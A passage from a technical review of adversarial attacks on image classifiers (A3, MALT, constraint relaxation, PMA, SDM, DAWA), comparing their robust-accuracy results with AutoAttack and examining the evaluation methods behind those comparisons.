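| PGD | 60.65 | 54.29 | 51.50 | 52.98 |
| PGD, adaptive directions | 59.61 | 53.37 | 51.08 | 38.08 |
| PGD, adaptive directions and dropping | 59.51 | 53.23 | 51.04 | 36.72 |
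| ODI | 59.74 | 53.49 | 51.13 | 38.56 |
| ODI, adaptive directions | 59.65 | 53.34 | 51.09 | 37.92 |
| ODI, adaptive directions and dropping | 59.51 | 53.26 | 51.00 | 36.75 |
| AutoAttack | 59.66 | 53.33 | 51.06 | 36.62 |

With adaptive directions alone, ODI came within three images of AutoAttack on the first three models. Dropping images as well put it 6 to 15 images ahead. On FeaScatter, dropping images lowered robust accuracy by more than a point, but the result was still slightly above AutoAttack's figure, so the win over AutoAttack in the main comparison must have needed a larger budget.

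Dropping saves steps but isn't necessary if the attack runs long enough. On the four models for which Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation, adaptive directions alone also beat AutoAttack, but needed more steps.

The choice of base attack hardly mattered once both strategies were in use. The PGD and ODI versions ended within four images of each other on every model, despite starting almost 1,500 images apart on FeaScatter. Since the two versions then work in nearly the same way, these small differences also give some idea of how much A3's results vary by chance.

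### The CVPR 2021 competition

An early form of A3 won a competition on attacking defended models, held with the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Tsinghua University and Alibaba organized it, and 1,681 teams took part. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the six best entries.

Teams submitted code, which the organizers ran on 13 CIFAR-10 models and 2 ImageNet models. The second and final stages used 15 secret models, so teams could not tune their attacks to them. The score was the average percentage of misclassified images. Each attack could average at most 100 backward and 200 forward passes per image.

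Liu's team came first in all three stages. Its final score was 51.104, and the next five teams scored between 50.887 and 50.961. Across 15 models with 10,000 images each, its lead over second place was about 215 misclassifications, or 14 per model. The winning entry used 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps, biased ODI directions and a rule that dropped difficult images.

AutoAttack could not have entered the competition because it uses too many backward passes. On the TRADES model, for example, it averages about 1,040 per test image, ten times the limit. The result therefore shows that A3 was the best of many attacks under a tight limit on models its developers had not seen, but it isn't direct evidence that A3 is stronger than AutoAttack.

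The other leading entries suggest that both of A3's ideas are sound. The fourth-placed team replaced ODI's random directions with the logits of a randomly chosen real image, which raised its first-stage score from 52.23 to 52.40. That 0.17-point gain is close to what adaptive directions achieved on conventional models. Several teams also moved steps from some images to others. The third-placed team estimated that about 50% of images break easily and 40% almost never do, so the remaining 10% decide the ranking. Two of LAFEAT's developers took second place using its scaled loss without the trained heads, and they gave the steps saved on broken images to the unbroken ones.

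### What dropping images does to the estimate

A3 counts every dropped image as robust. If an adversarial example exists for such an image, the reported robust accuracy is too high. Dropping images can therefore understate A3's strength but not overstate it, so it does not invalidate A3's wins over AutoAttack.

A3 provides much weaker evidence about individual images. In the worked example, it labels 500 images robust after 32 steps each, whereas AutoAttack runs 1,000 steps of APGD on each surviving image before starting its other two attacks. A3's list is therefore unreliable for an evaluator who wants to know which images are robust, and not just how many.

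Some of the images on that list are not robust. On the manifold regularization model, A3 left 89 images unbroken and standard LAFEAT left 22, so at least 67 of A3's 89 have adversarial examples. It is unclear from the published totals whether A3 dropped these images too early or attacked them at length and failed.

The statistics behind the rule cannot settle this either. Liu and colleagues called an image hard if ODI had not broken it in 2,000 steps. They showed that low loss predicts failure for an ODI attack, which is also the kind of attack A3 uses. They would have counted an image that only another method can break as hard, and dropping it would have looked correct.

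Gradient masking makes this problem worse because it can keep the loss low on images that have adversarial examples. AutoAttack passes such images to Square Attack, which needs no gradients, whereas A3 drops them or tries the same method again. Square Attack broke far more images than the gradient attacks did on the model of Xiao and colleagues, so A3's rule could discard many vulnerable images there.

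Even without masking, loss is an imperfect guide. The competition's fifth-placed team, which also used loss to select images for longer attacks, warned that a high loss only partly predicts success and that the prediction improves with more steps. A3 first drops images when loss is least predictive, but it limits the damage by dropping only a tenth of them at that point.

The cuts are also fixed percentages, regardless of how many images are close to breaking. If 1,000 of 5,000 unbroken images were that close, the later restarts would still attack only 150. From the second restart on, the attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, by Pan, Wu and colleagues, instead retries only images whose margin loss was below 0.05 in the previous attempt, so the number it retries can vary with the model. The third-placed team in the competition first attacked each image with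 a larger limit, such as twice the permitted change, and dropped those that withstood it. By the team's own count, this wrongly excluded only about 0.01% of images.

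## MALT, which chooses target classes differently

MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) runs the same kind of targeted attack as APGD-T, but it targets the nine wrong classes that appear closest to the image when it treats the network as linear, rather than the nine with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) compares MALT with AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models. It reports that MALT broke more images on eight of the nine models and the same number on the other. The largest difference was seven images.

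### Nine targets out of 999

PGD on the margin loss pushes an image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which it may never be able to reach. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that takes a single number and has three classes. Moving the input to the right raises the first wrong class, but never above the true class within the perturbation limit. Moving it far enough to the left raises the second wrong class above the true one. An attack from a random starting point goes right half the time and fails, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues propose, uses one run for each wrong class and always succeeds here. They proved that it finds the best possible attack on any linear classifier if it tries every wrong class.

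On ImageNet, trying every class at APGD-T's 100 steps per target would take 99,900 steps per image, so researchers try only some of the classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced Carlini and Wagner's attack, looked for the easiest ImageNet target among 100 randomly chosen classes. Gowal and colleagues suggested targeting only the classes with the highest logits, and AutoAttack does this in both APGD-T and FAB-T.

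AutoAttack therefore never targets 990 of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, or 90 of the 99 on CIFAR-100. It can still move an image into one of them, because APGD-CE and Square Attack succeed with any wrong class, and a targeted run succeeds even if the image ends up in a wrong class other than its target.

A class with a high logit is close to overtaking the true class, but the logit doesn't measure how fast an attack can close the remaining difference. Melamed and colleagues call this rate the "slope" in their conference slides.

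### The nearest class in a linear model

For a linear classifier, the distance to each wrong class has an exact formula. Let the logit of class i be F_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i, so that w_i is its gradient, and let y be the true class, which the model predicts correctly. If an attack adds a change z to the image, the true class's lead over class i becomes

F_y(x) − F_i(x) − (w_i − w_y)·z

The label can change once this lead reaches zero. For a given length of z, the last term is largest when z points along w_i − w_y, and it then equals ‖z‖ · ‖w_i − w_y‖. The shortest change that brings class i level with the true class therefore has length

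d_i = ( F_y(x) − F_i(x) ) / ‖w_i − w_y‖

The numerator is the difference in logits that the attack must close, and the denominator is the speed at which it can close it. The easiest target is the class with the smallest d_i. (In the lemma that Melamed and colleagues print, the sign is reversed and the constants b_i are missing, but their algorithm uses the complete logits.)

Take an image with two pixel values and three classes, where A is the true class:

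| Class | Logit | Gradient | Gradient minus A's | Length of that difference | A's lead | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (1, 0) | – | – | – | – |
| B | 4 | (1.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | (4, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

B has the higher logit, but C is nearer. Suppose the change to the image can have a length of at most 0.5. The best attack on B changes the image by (0.4, −0.3), which gives logits of 5.4 for A, 4.9 for B and 3.4 for C, so the model still predicts A. The best attack on C changes it by (0.3, 0.4), which gives logits of 5.3 for A and 5.8 for C, so the attack succeeds. An evaluator who had enough compute for only one target and chose it by logit would wrongly count this image as robust.

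The formula measures the change by its Euclidean length, while the tests of MALT cap the change to each pixel value separately. Under such a cap, the best attack on a linear model changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed, so the correct denominator is the L1 norm of the gradient difference, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses this norm to measure how sensitive a logit is to L-infinity changes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, likewise match the gradient norm to the type of limit when they estimate the distance to the boundary.

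The two norms can rank classes differently. Suppose two wrong classes trail the true class by the same amount, and their gradient differences over four pixel values are (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Both have a Euclidean length of 3, so the formula gives both classes the same distance. Their L1 norms are 3 and 6, so under an L-infinity limit the second class needs only half as large a change. In the three-class example, C is nearer under either norm. A score based on the L1 norm would suit the tests better and take no extra passes through the network.

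### The algorithm

MALT applies the linear formula to a neural network, using the gradients at the original image:

1. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits as candidates.
2. It computes the gradient of each candidate's logit, which takes one backward pass per class, and from this the distance d_i.
3. It sorts the candidates by distance and keeps the nearest nine.
4. It runs APGD for 100 steps against each of the nine in turn, and stops at the first success.

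For a target class t, APGD increases the targeted DLR loss, which Croce and Hein define as

( z(t) − z(y) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. APGD-T uses the same loss and the same number of steps, so the two attacks differ only in their targets.

The 100 candidates cover every wrong class on CIFAR-100 but only about a tenth of them on ImageNet. This limit doesn't seem to weaken the attack, since Melamed and colleagues tested one model, Swin-L, with all of ImageNet's classes scored and found the same robust accuracy as with 100 candidates, 59.84%. The ranking adds 100 backward passes to an attack of at most 900 steps, but they report that MALT is still about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet.

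The earlier attacks DeepFool (2016) and the untargeted version of FAB use the same linear calculation, repeating it at every step to select which class to approach next. MALT does it once, before the attack begins, which keeps the computation manageable with 1,000 classes. However, this approach works only if the ranking at the original image still holds near the edge of the permitted region.

MALT's advantage also depends on the attack that follows the ranking. On Swin-L, Melamed and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.52% when APGD used cross-entropy and 60.64% when FAB replaced APGD. Both variants were weaker than AutoAttack, which reduced robust accuracy to 59.90%.

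### Near-linearity around an image

Melamed and colleagues argue that the ranking holds because networks are almost linear at what they call the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial examples. They support this with a theorem and measurements.

The theorem is about a network with two layers and one output, which gradient descent trains to separate two classes. It makes three main assumptions:

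- The training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves a large share of the input dimensions unused.
- Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start at random values.
- The activation function is smooth, and its slope never falls below some positive constant. This excludes the common ReLU function, whose slope is zero for negative inputs.

Under these assumptions, the first layer's weights keep their random initial values in directions perpendicular to the data, because the data provide no training signal there. This makes the network easy to analyse in those directions. Let D be the number of perpendicular dimensions. If an input moves a distance R in a perpendicular direction, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes, with high probability, by at most a constant times R/√D, apart from logarithmic factors. The size of that part stays above a fixed value. The gradient therefore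 hardly changes relative to its size for moves much shorter than √D.

The models in MALT's tests do not meet these conditions. They are deep networks with 100 or 1,000 classes, while a two-class network has only one wrong class and so no targets to rank. Adversarial training is also a problem, because the attacked images would generally lie outside the data's subspace and so change weights that must stay random for the proof to hold.

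Melamed and colleagues took their measurements on two of the tested models, one for each dataset. They moved each test image to the edge of the permitted region in 100 equal steps and compared the gradient along the way with the gradient at the start. It changed very little in random directions and more in the direction of the gradient, where an attack would go. The average relative change was nearly the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as one from the other dataset. They count this as evidence of near-linearity, since their definition requires that the change not grow with input size.

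Averages over all test images may not reflect the images on which MALT and AutoAttack get different results. On one ImageNet image that MALT broke and AutoAttack did not, the logits changed visibly less linearly than in the other examples. Melamed and colleagues suspect this is because the image is hard to attack. If so, the linear approximation is least accurate on the images where MALT could outperform AutoAttack.

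### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The table gives robust accuracies in percent, and a positive gap means MALT was stronger. Surnames and plus signs distinguish models of similar design. The last column gives the gap as a number of images.

| Dataset | Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Gap | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, Gowal | 36.88 | 36.81 | +0.07 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, Wang | 38.83 | 38.79 | +0.04 | 4 |
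| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, Wang | 42.67 | 42.66 | +0.01 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, Cui | 39.18 | 39.18 | 0.00 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.90 | 59.84 | +0.06 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.88 | 58.82 | +0.06 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52 | 56.48 | +0.04 | 2 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96 | 57.94 | +0.02 | 1 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 56.56 | 56.54 | +0.02 | 1 |

The ImageNet comparison is more careful than the CIFAR-100 one. Melamed and colleagues noticed that newer versions of the PyTorch library slightly changed the models' accuracy even on unaltered images, so they reran AutoAttack instead of using the leaderboard's figures. For CIFAR-100, they copied AutoAttack's results from the RobustBench website.

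On Swin-L, Melamed and colleagues also tested the effect of the targets alone. APGD against the nine classes with the highest logits left 59.94% of images correctly classified, and APGD against MALT's nine left 59.84%, a difference of five images. AutoAttack, which adds three other attacks to the high-logit targets, left only two fewer images correctly classified than APGD alone, so on this model changing the targets helped more than adding the other attacks.

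MALT's gain was small in absolute terms. It broke 967 of the images that Swin-L had classified correctly, compared with 962 for APGD with the usual targets. The classes with the nine highest logits already include a workable target for almost every image that MALT can break. It is unknown how many more images an attack on all 999 classes would break.

In Melamed and colleagues' first two examples, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. An attack that tried classes in logit order, at 100 steps each, would need about 5,200 steps to finish with the 52nd, while MALT reaches it within 900. MALT also tends to succeed sooner on ordinary images, because more of its successes come from the first target it tries.

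### The counting rule for CIFAR-100

Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack broke, on all nine models. They conclude that MALT removes the need for any attack other than APGD. Their appendix makes this hard to accept for CIFAR-100.

APGD starts from a random point, so its results vary slightly between runs. Melamed and colleagues report that this affected their CIFAR-100 experiments. They therefore ran MALT five times on each model and kept the best result, while taking AutoAttack's figure from the website. They also credited MALT only with images whose successful target class was outside the nine with the highest logits. APGD-T targets those nine classes too, so it could have broken the same images from a different starting point, and such successes would not show that MALT's targets were better.

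The rule is a sensible way to find images that MALT broke because of its targets. It is less suitable for comparing totals, because it leaves out random differences that could favor either attack. Suppose AutoAttack breaks 6,000 images, and one run of MALT misses five of these but breaks four others through unusual targets. MALT's total is 5,999, one fewer than AutoAttack's. If the evaluator attributes the five misses to chance and credits the four successes, MALT appears to be four images ahead, and this way of counting could never show it behind.

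It is unclear whether the CIFAR-100 results in the table follow this method, but the appendix offers some evidence that they do. It shows nine images that meet the rule. Seven come from the Gowal model and one from Wang's larger model, matching the gaps in the table for those models. The ninth comes from Wang's smaller model, where the gap is four images, so either the appendix omits three examples or the total includes other successes.

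The Cui model raises another problem for the claim that MALT matched all of AutoAttack's successes. The model's robust accuracy is the same under both attacks, so if the claim is true, they must have broken exactly the same images out of 10,000, which is unlikely for attacks whose results vary from run to run. Checking this would also require AutoAttack's result for each image, and the website gives only totals. Melamed and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract on the conference's website than in the paper's abstract, leaving out the word "all" when they describe MALT as matching AutoAttack's successes.

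For CIFAR-100, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that a few images have adversarial examples in classes APGD-T never targets and MALT finds some of them. These successes hold under any counting rule. On ImageNet, Melamed and colleagues ran both attacks themselves and mention no such problem with randomness, so the claim that MALT outperforms AutoAttack is more credible there.

MALT needs gradients both to choose its target classes and to attack them, so even on ImageNet it applies only to models with usable gradients. It therefore could not replace Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

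### Why CIFAR-10 leaves little room for better targets

On CIFAR-10, APGD-T already attacks all nine wrong classes, so MALT would run the same attacks in a different order. It might save time by reaching a successful target earlier, but apart from random variation it would break the same images. Melamed and colleagues did not include CIFAR-10 in their comparison.

Attacking each wrong class separately helps on CIFAR-10, but most of the benefit comes from the few most probable classes. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 20-step attacks on an adversarially trained network. The untargeted margin loss broke 49.13% of the CIFAR-10 images, and separate attacks on the wrong classes broke 51.36%. Another test targeted only the classes with the highest predicted probabilities, and therefore the highest logits.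 Attacking the top three classes achieved 99.13% of the result of attacking all nine, and attacking the top five achieved 99.78%.

CIFAR-100 has eleven times as many wrong classes, but the corresponding figures were higher, at 99.49% and 99.82%. If these are ratios of success rates, attacking only the top five classes missed about 14 images in 10,000 that attacking all 99 would have broken, and attacking the top nine would miss fewer. A better choice of targets could therefore gain at most about as much on that network as MALT gained on other CIFAR-100 models, which was zero to seven images.

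Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the target classes by the model's probabilities for an attacked version of the image instead of the original, and found only a limited improvement.

Later work has not always adopted MALT's ranking. Scionis and colleagues still target the nine wrong classes with the highest confidence in their 2026 evaluation framework. Their software divides a fixed budget among many attacks according to how much each one improves the result. For L-infinity changes, it gave targeted runs only 100 of 12,000 passes and gave most of the rest to restarts of untargeted attacks. Attacks were compared by the size of the change they needed, not by robust accuracy at a single limit. The software had no option to choose targets by distance, so it is unknown whether MALT's targets would have received a larger share.

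## Two low-cost attacks from 2024 and 2025

The constraint relaxation attack (CR) lets PGD search outside the permitted region for part of each run, then pulls the image back inside. Pan and colleagues tested it on 105 RobustBench models, and it reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, typically by about 0.1 points. The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) instead replaces the logits in the margin loss with probabilities. Xie and colleagues built it to test models on a million images, for which AutoAttack is too slow. PMA alone beat AutoAttack on only 2 of 29 models, by three images each time. Both attacks need little compute, and CR used about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack.

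### Searching outside the limit

CR first runs an ordinary PGD attack, which it uses only to pick target classes. It ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the resulting image and targets the top log C in turn, where C is the number of classes and log C is rounded down. If the logarithm is natural, that gives two targets on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet.

Each targeted run starts from the original image and repeats this update:

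x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇(L(x, y) − L(x, t))), ε′ )

Here t is the target class, α is the step size, and ε′ is the current limit on the change to each pixel value. If L is the cross-entropy loss, the sums over all classes cancel, and the difference is z(t) − z(y), the margin loss for that target.

A run has 150 steps, in five intervals of 30. The step size is half the permitted change ε in the first interval and halves in each later one. Within an interval, the limit changes as follows:

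- Steps 1 to 10: ε′ = ε + α
- Step 21: ε′ = ε − α
- All other steps: ε′ = ε

The table shows the schedule for CIFAR, where ε is 8. All values are in units of 1/255.

| Interval | Step size | Limit in steps 1–10 | Limit at step 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 7.75 |

After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the ordinary limit and tests that copy on the model. It stops when the model mislabels the copy, so every success lies within the same limit that AutoAttack uses.

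Loosening the limit can help because the best direction for one pixel value depends on the others. Suppose two pixel values may each change by at most 8, and the model makes a mistake at (+8, −8). When the first change is +8, the gradient may push the second value up, so PGD ends at (+8, +8) and fails. If the gradient for the second value points down once the first change reaches +12, the search with the looser limit reaches (+12, −12). Clipping then gives (+8, −8), and the attack succeeds. The tighter limit at step 21 instead acts as a partial restart, moving pixel values off the edge of the region.

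Pan and colleagues also base an argument on the volume of the search region. For an image with n pixel values, loosening enlarges this volume by a factor of (1 + α/ε)ⁿ, which is about 10⁵⁴¹ for a CIFAR image in the first interval. This factor is little evidence of the attack's strength, because an adversarial example must still lie in the original region and each run follows a single path through the larger one.

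Removing the loosening and keeping everything else gives better evidence. The table lists robust accuracies in percent, with each model named after its developers.

| Model | AutoAttack | CR without loosening | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson (first) | 73.71 | 73.71 | 73.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Amini | 72.08 | 72.12 | 71.85 |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson (second) | 71.59 | 71.61 | 71.42 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang (larger) | 42.67 | 42.76 | 42.57 |
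| CIFAR-100, Cui | 39.18 | 39.27 | 39.13 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang (smaller) | 38.83 | 38.85 | 38.67 |

Without loosening, the attack broke as many images as AutoAttack on one model and 2 to 9 fewer on each of the other five. With loosening, it broke another 12 to 27 images on each model, enough to beat AutoAttack on all six. When Pan and colleagues added loosening to AutoAttack's APGD component, it broke only three more images on one CIFAR-10 model and five more on another.

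Like A3, CR soon stops attacking images that look hard to break. The 0.05 threshold for its restarts must refer to the true class's lead, because the margin loss is negative on every unbroken image. On one CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues, 6,755 images survived, but the attack averaged only 62 backward passes per test image. That is at most 92 per survivor on average, so many survivors cannot have received even one full run of 150 steps. CR's list of robust images is therefore no more reliable than A3's, although its successes are just as valid.

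### Results on 105 models

CR had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 54 of 60 CIFAR-10 models, 28 of 30 CIFAR-100 models and 13 of 15 ImageNet models. Pan and colleagues averaged CR's results over three runs and listed them for 50 of the more robust models. The table gives the gap between CR and AutoAttack on each of these 50 in percentage points, with positive values where CR was stronger.

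| Dataset | Models listed | Lowest gap | Median gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.03 | +0.095 | +0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet | 5 | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

On 42 of the 50 models, accuracy under CR was 0.01 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. For nine CIFAR-10 models, RobustBench also lists a best known accuracy slightly below AutoAttack's figure, and CR's figure was lower still on all nine.

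The largest gap, 71 images, was on a CIFAR-10 model by Bai and colleagues that mixes the outputs of two classifiers. Another of their models had the largest gap on CIFAR-100. The second-largest gap on CIFAR-10, 52 images, was on the Geometry model, where A3 had beaten AutoAttack by only 11. On AWP, however, CR only matched A3. Both left 59.98% of images correctly classified, and standard LAFEAT left 59.97%.

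Compared with MALT on four CIFAR-100 models, CR broke 8 to 12 more images on three and six fewer on the fourth, a model by Gowal and colleagues. If CR attacks only four classes on CIFAR-100, as the natural logarithm implies, it used fewer than half as many targets as MALT, which attacks nine.

The published results identify three of the ten models on which CR did not win. CR broke three fewer images than AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model by Huang and colleagues, three fewer on an ImageNet model by Amini and colleagues, and one fewer on another ImageNet model. These differences are small enough to be chance. In the ablation test, CR's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues was three images higher than in the main comparison.

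The defence method does not explain the losses either, since CR beat AutoAttack by 23 images on the CIFAR-10 model by Amini and colleagues. Of the other seven models, five are for CIFAR-10 and two are for CIFAR-100, and all are from the less robust half. The totals do not show whether CR lost or tied on them.

Pan and colleagues compared the attacks image by image on two CIFAR-10 models. On the model by Cui and colleagues, CR broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. On a model by Wang and colleagues, CR broke 15 images that AutoAttack missed, and AutoAttack broke 5 that CR missed. The attacks therefore disagreed on 20 images of that second comparison, although their totals differed by ten.

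They then reran AutoAttack on the 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on ten and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight. On average, a rerun broke about two of the 18. An unlucky AutoAttack run therefore doesn't explain most of CR's lead on this model.

However, the test covers only images on which AutoAttack had already failed. With other seeds, AutoAttack might also have broken some of the 6,755 images that withstood both attacks, or missed some that it broke the first time. Pan and colleagues suggest that CR may be better seen as a complement to AutoAttack than as a replacement.

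### A margin between probabilities

PMA's loss is p_max − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Like the logit margin, it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. While the model still classifies an image correctly, however, the two losses push the image in different directions.

The logit margin depends on only two logits, whereas every logit affects every probability. Xie and colleagues show that the gradient of the probability margin is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

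∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first term lowers the true class's probability in favour of any other class, and the second raises one particular wrong class. With equal weights, they would add up to the gradient of the logit margin. While the true class leads, the first term has the larger weight.

The example below has three classes, A, B and C, and A is the true class. The last three columns show how fast the probability margin changes as each logit rises. For the logit margin, these values are always −1, +1 and 0.

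| Logits of A, B, C | Logit margin | Probability margin | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.37 | +0.29 | +0.08 |
| 2, 1.9, 1 | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.42 | +0.41 | +0.01 |

In the first row, A's probability is well above the others. Raising C's logit increases the loss slightly, because it takes more probability from A than from B. The attack can therefore move towards C as well, and C may be the easier class to reach. In the second row, B's probability is close to A's and C has little effect on the loss, so the attack concentrates on B, much as it would with the logit margin.

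PMA's probability margin loss has the weakness that the DLR loss was meant to avoid. Its gradient vanishes, as does that of cross-entropy, when a defence scales up its logits. PMA should therefore perform poorly on models like that of Atzmon and colleagues. Xie and colleagues tested it on leading RobustBench models instead, where such extreme logits are less likely.

The new loss helped most in simple attacks. It gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the DLR loss and the logit margin on all 29 models when used in plain PGD or APGD for 100 steps. Its lead was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points, which fits the idea that the other classes' logits matter more when there are more classes.

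PMA combines this loss with the two-stage procedure of Margin Decomposition (MD). It optimizes one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of 100 steps and the full probability margin for the rest. PMA was stronger than MD on every model, but by at most 0.55 points, so MD's first stage already provided part of the new loss's benefit.

### PMA alone and in ensembles

PMA alone was stronger than AutoAttack on two of the 29 models, equal on one, and weaker on the other 26, by 0.01 to 0.37 points. Xie and colleagues write that it was stronger on three CIFAR-10 models, but their table shows a tie on one of these, at 71.10%. The median difference over all 29 models was 0.10 points in AutoAttack's favour.

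The two wins are also fragile. PMA leads by three images on each model when compared with Xie and colleagues' own runs of AutoAttack, but by only two and one when compared with the AutoAttack figures that Pan and colleagues give.

PMA had only 100 steps and might do better with more, but the published tests did not include longer runs. Splitting the same 100 steps into two or five restarts made PMA weaker on every model tested.

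Xie and colleagues also combined PMA with other attacks. PMA+ runs PMA and APGD-T, AutoAttack's strongest component, and takes about a quarter of AutoAttack's running time. It beat AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. So on these models, adding PMA to APGD-T helps more than adding AutoAttack's other three attacks. A larger ensemble runs PMA and 16 other attacks in sequence, most of them versions of PGD and APGD with different losses.

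Ten CIFAR-10 models appear in both papers, so the papers' results on them can be compared. The AutoAttack figures below come from Pan and colleagues.

| Model | AutoAttack | PMA | PMA+ | 17 attacks | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | 71.07 | 71.10 | 71.05 | 71.00 | 70.99 |
| Wang (larger) | 70.69 | 70.67 | 70.61 | 70.56 | 70.56 |
| Bai | 68.06 | 68.43 | 67.91 | 67.07 | 67.35 |
| Cui | 67.73 | 67.72 | 67.63 | 67.57 | 67.55 |
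| Wang (smaller) | 67.31 | 67.33 | 67.20 | 67.20 | 67.21 |
| Rebuffi (first) | 66.58 | 66.80 | 66.57 | 66.52 | 66.51 |
| Gowal, 2021 | 66.11 | 66.24 | 66.09 | 66.04 | 66.08 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 65.88 | 65.95 | 65.86 | 65.82 | 65.74 |
| Huang | 65.79 | 65.87 | 65.72 | 65.68 | 65.71 |
| Rebuffi (second) | 64.64 | 64.69 | 64.60 | 64.52 | 64.47 |

CR alone did about as well as the 17 attacks combined. It was stronger on five models, equal on one and weaker on four, and the difference was at most eight images on every model except the one by Bai and colleagues. CR also beat PMA on all ten models.

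The model by Bai and colleagues is unusual because new attacks kept breaking more images. On this model, PMA broke 37 fewer images than AutoAttack, CR broke 71 more, and the 17 attacks together broke 99 more. On the other nine models, the last 12 attacks in the sequence together broke at most five more images.

The million-image test used CC1M, a set of photographs that Xie and colleagues selected from a larger collection of captioned web images. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the model's original answer, right or wrong. Under PMA, five leading ImageNet models kept their original answer on fewer than 19% of the photographs, compared with more than 59% of ImageNet's test images. Many of the web photographs probably show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the original answer is a weak guess and easy to change.

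Running AutoAttack on the full set would have taken months, so Xie and colleagues ran it on 10,000 of the images. AutoAttack's figure was 0.10 to 0.76 points lower than PMA's for all five models.

### Single attacks published since 2025

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) introduced SDM, which uses the same probability margin as PMA for its objective. SDM repeats a cycle of five stages. The first stage works only on the true class. Each later stage widens the margin while pushing down one of the other high probabilities, starting with the second-highest. A 1,000-step attack runs five cycles with 40 steps per stage.

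Liu and colleagues, a different group from A3's developers, tested SDM on networks they had trained themselves. On one CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack broke 190 images that PGD had missed, and SDM broke all but 20 of these. With 500 steps on eight CIFAR-10 models, SDM broke 0.70 to 2.29 percentage points more images than the best of PGD, APGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. That comparison left out the multi-targeted APGD-T, so it is little evidence of how SDM compares with AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues describe SDM as comparable to AutoAttack and report that the two are stronger together.

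DAWA (Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack) is reported to beat AutoAttack by far larger margins, but it works only against defences that use dummy classes. These models have two outputs for each class, a real one and a dummy. Training steers attacked images towards the dummy output of their true class. The model counts a dummy answer as the matching real class, so an attack that only makes the true class's dummy output score highest doesn't change the final prediction.

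Suppose the true class has a logit of 3, its dummy 2 and the highest-scoring other class 1. Raising the dummy's logit to 3.5 makes the ordinary margin loss positive, but the model still gives the right answer. An attack succeeds only if it raises another class above both the true class and its dummy.

DAWA's loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy. The true class's weight is

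w = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z(y) − z(dummy))))

and the dummy's is 1 − w. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of the tests, the logits in the example give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the dummy overtakes the true class, it gets the larger weight. The attack also divides the logits by the difference between the two highest, much as LAFEAT scales its loss.

Yu and colleagues tested three versions of a dummy-class defence called DUCAT, each built on a different form of adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracies in percent and the gap between AutoAttack and the longer, partly targeted DAWA.

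| Dataset | Training | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard (PGD) | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 | +29.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 | +25.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 | +10.35 |
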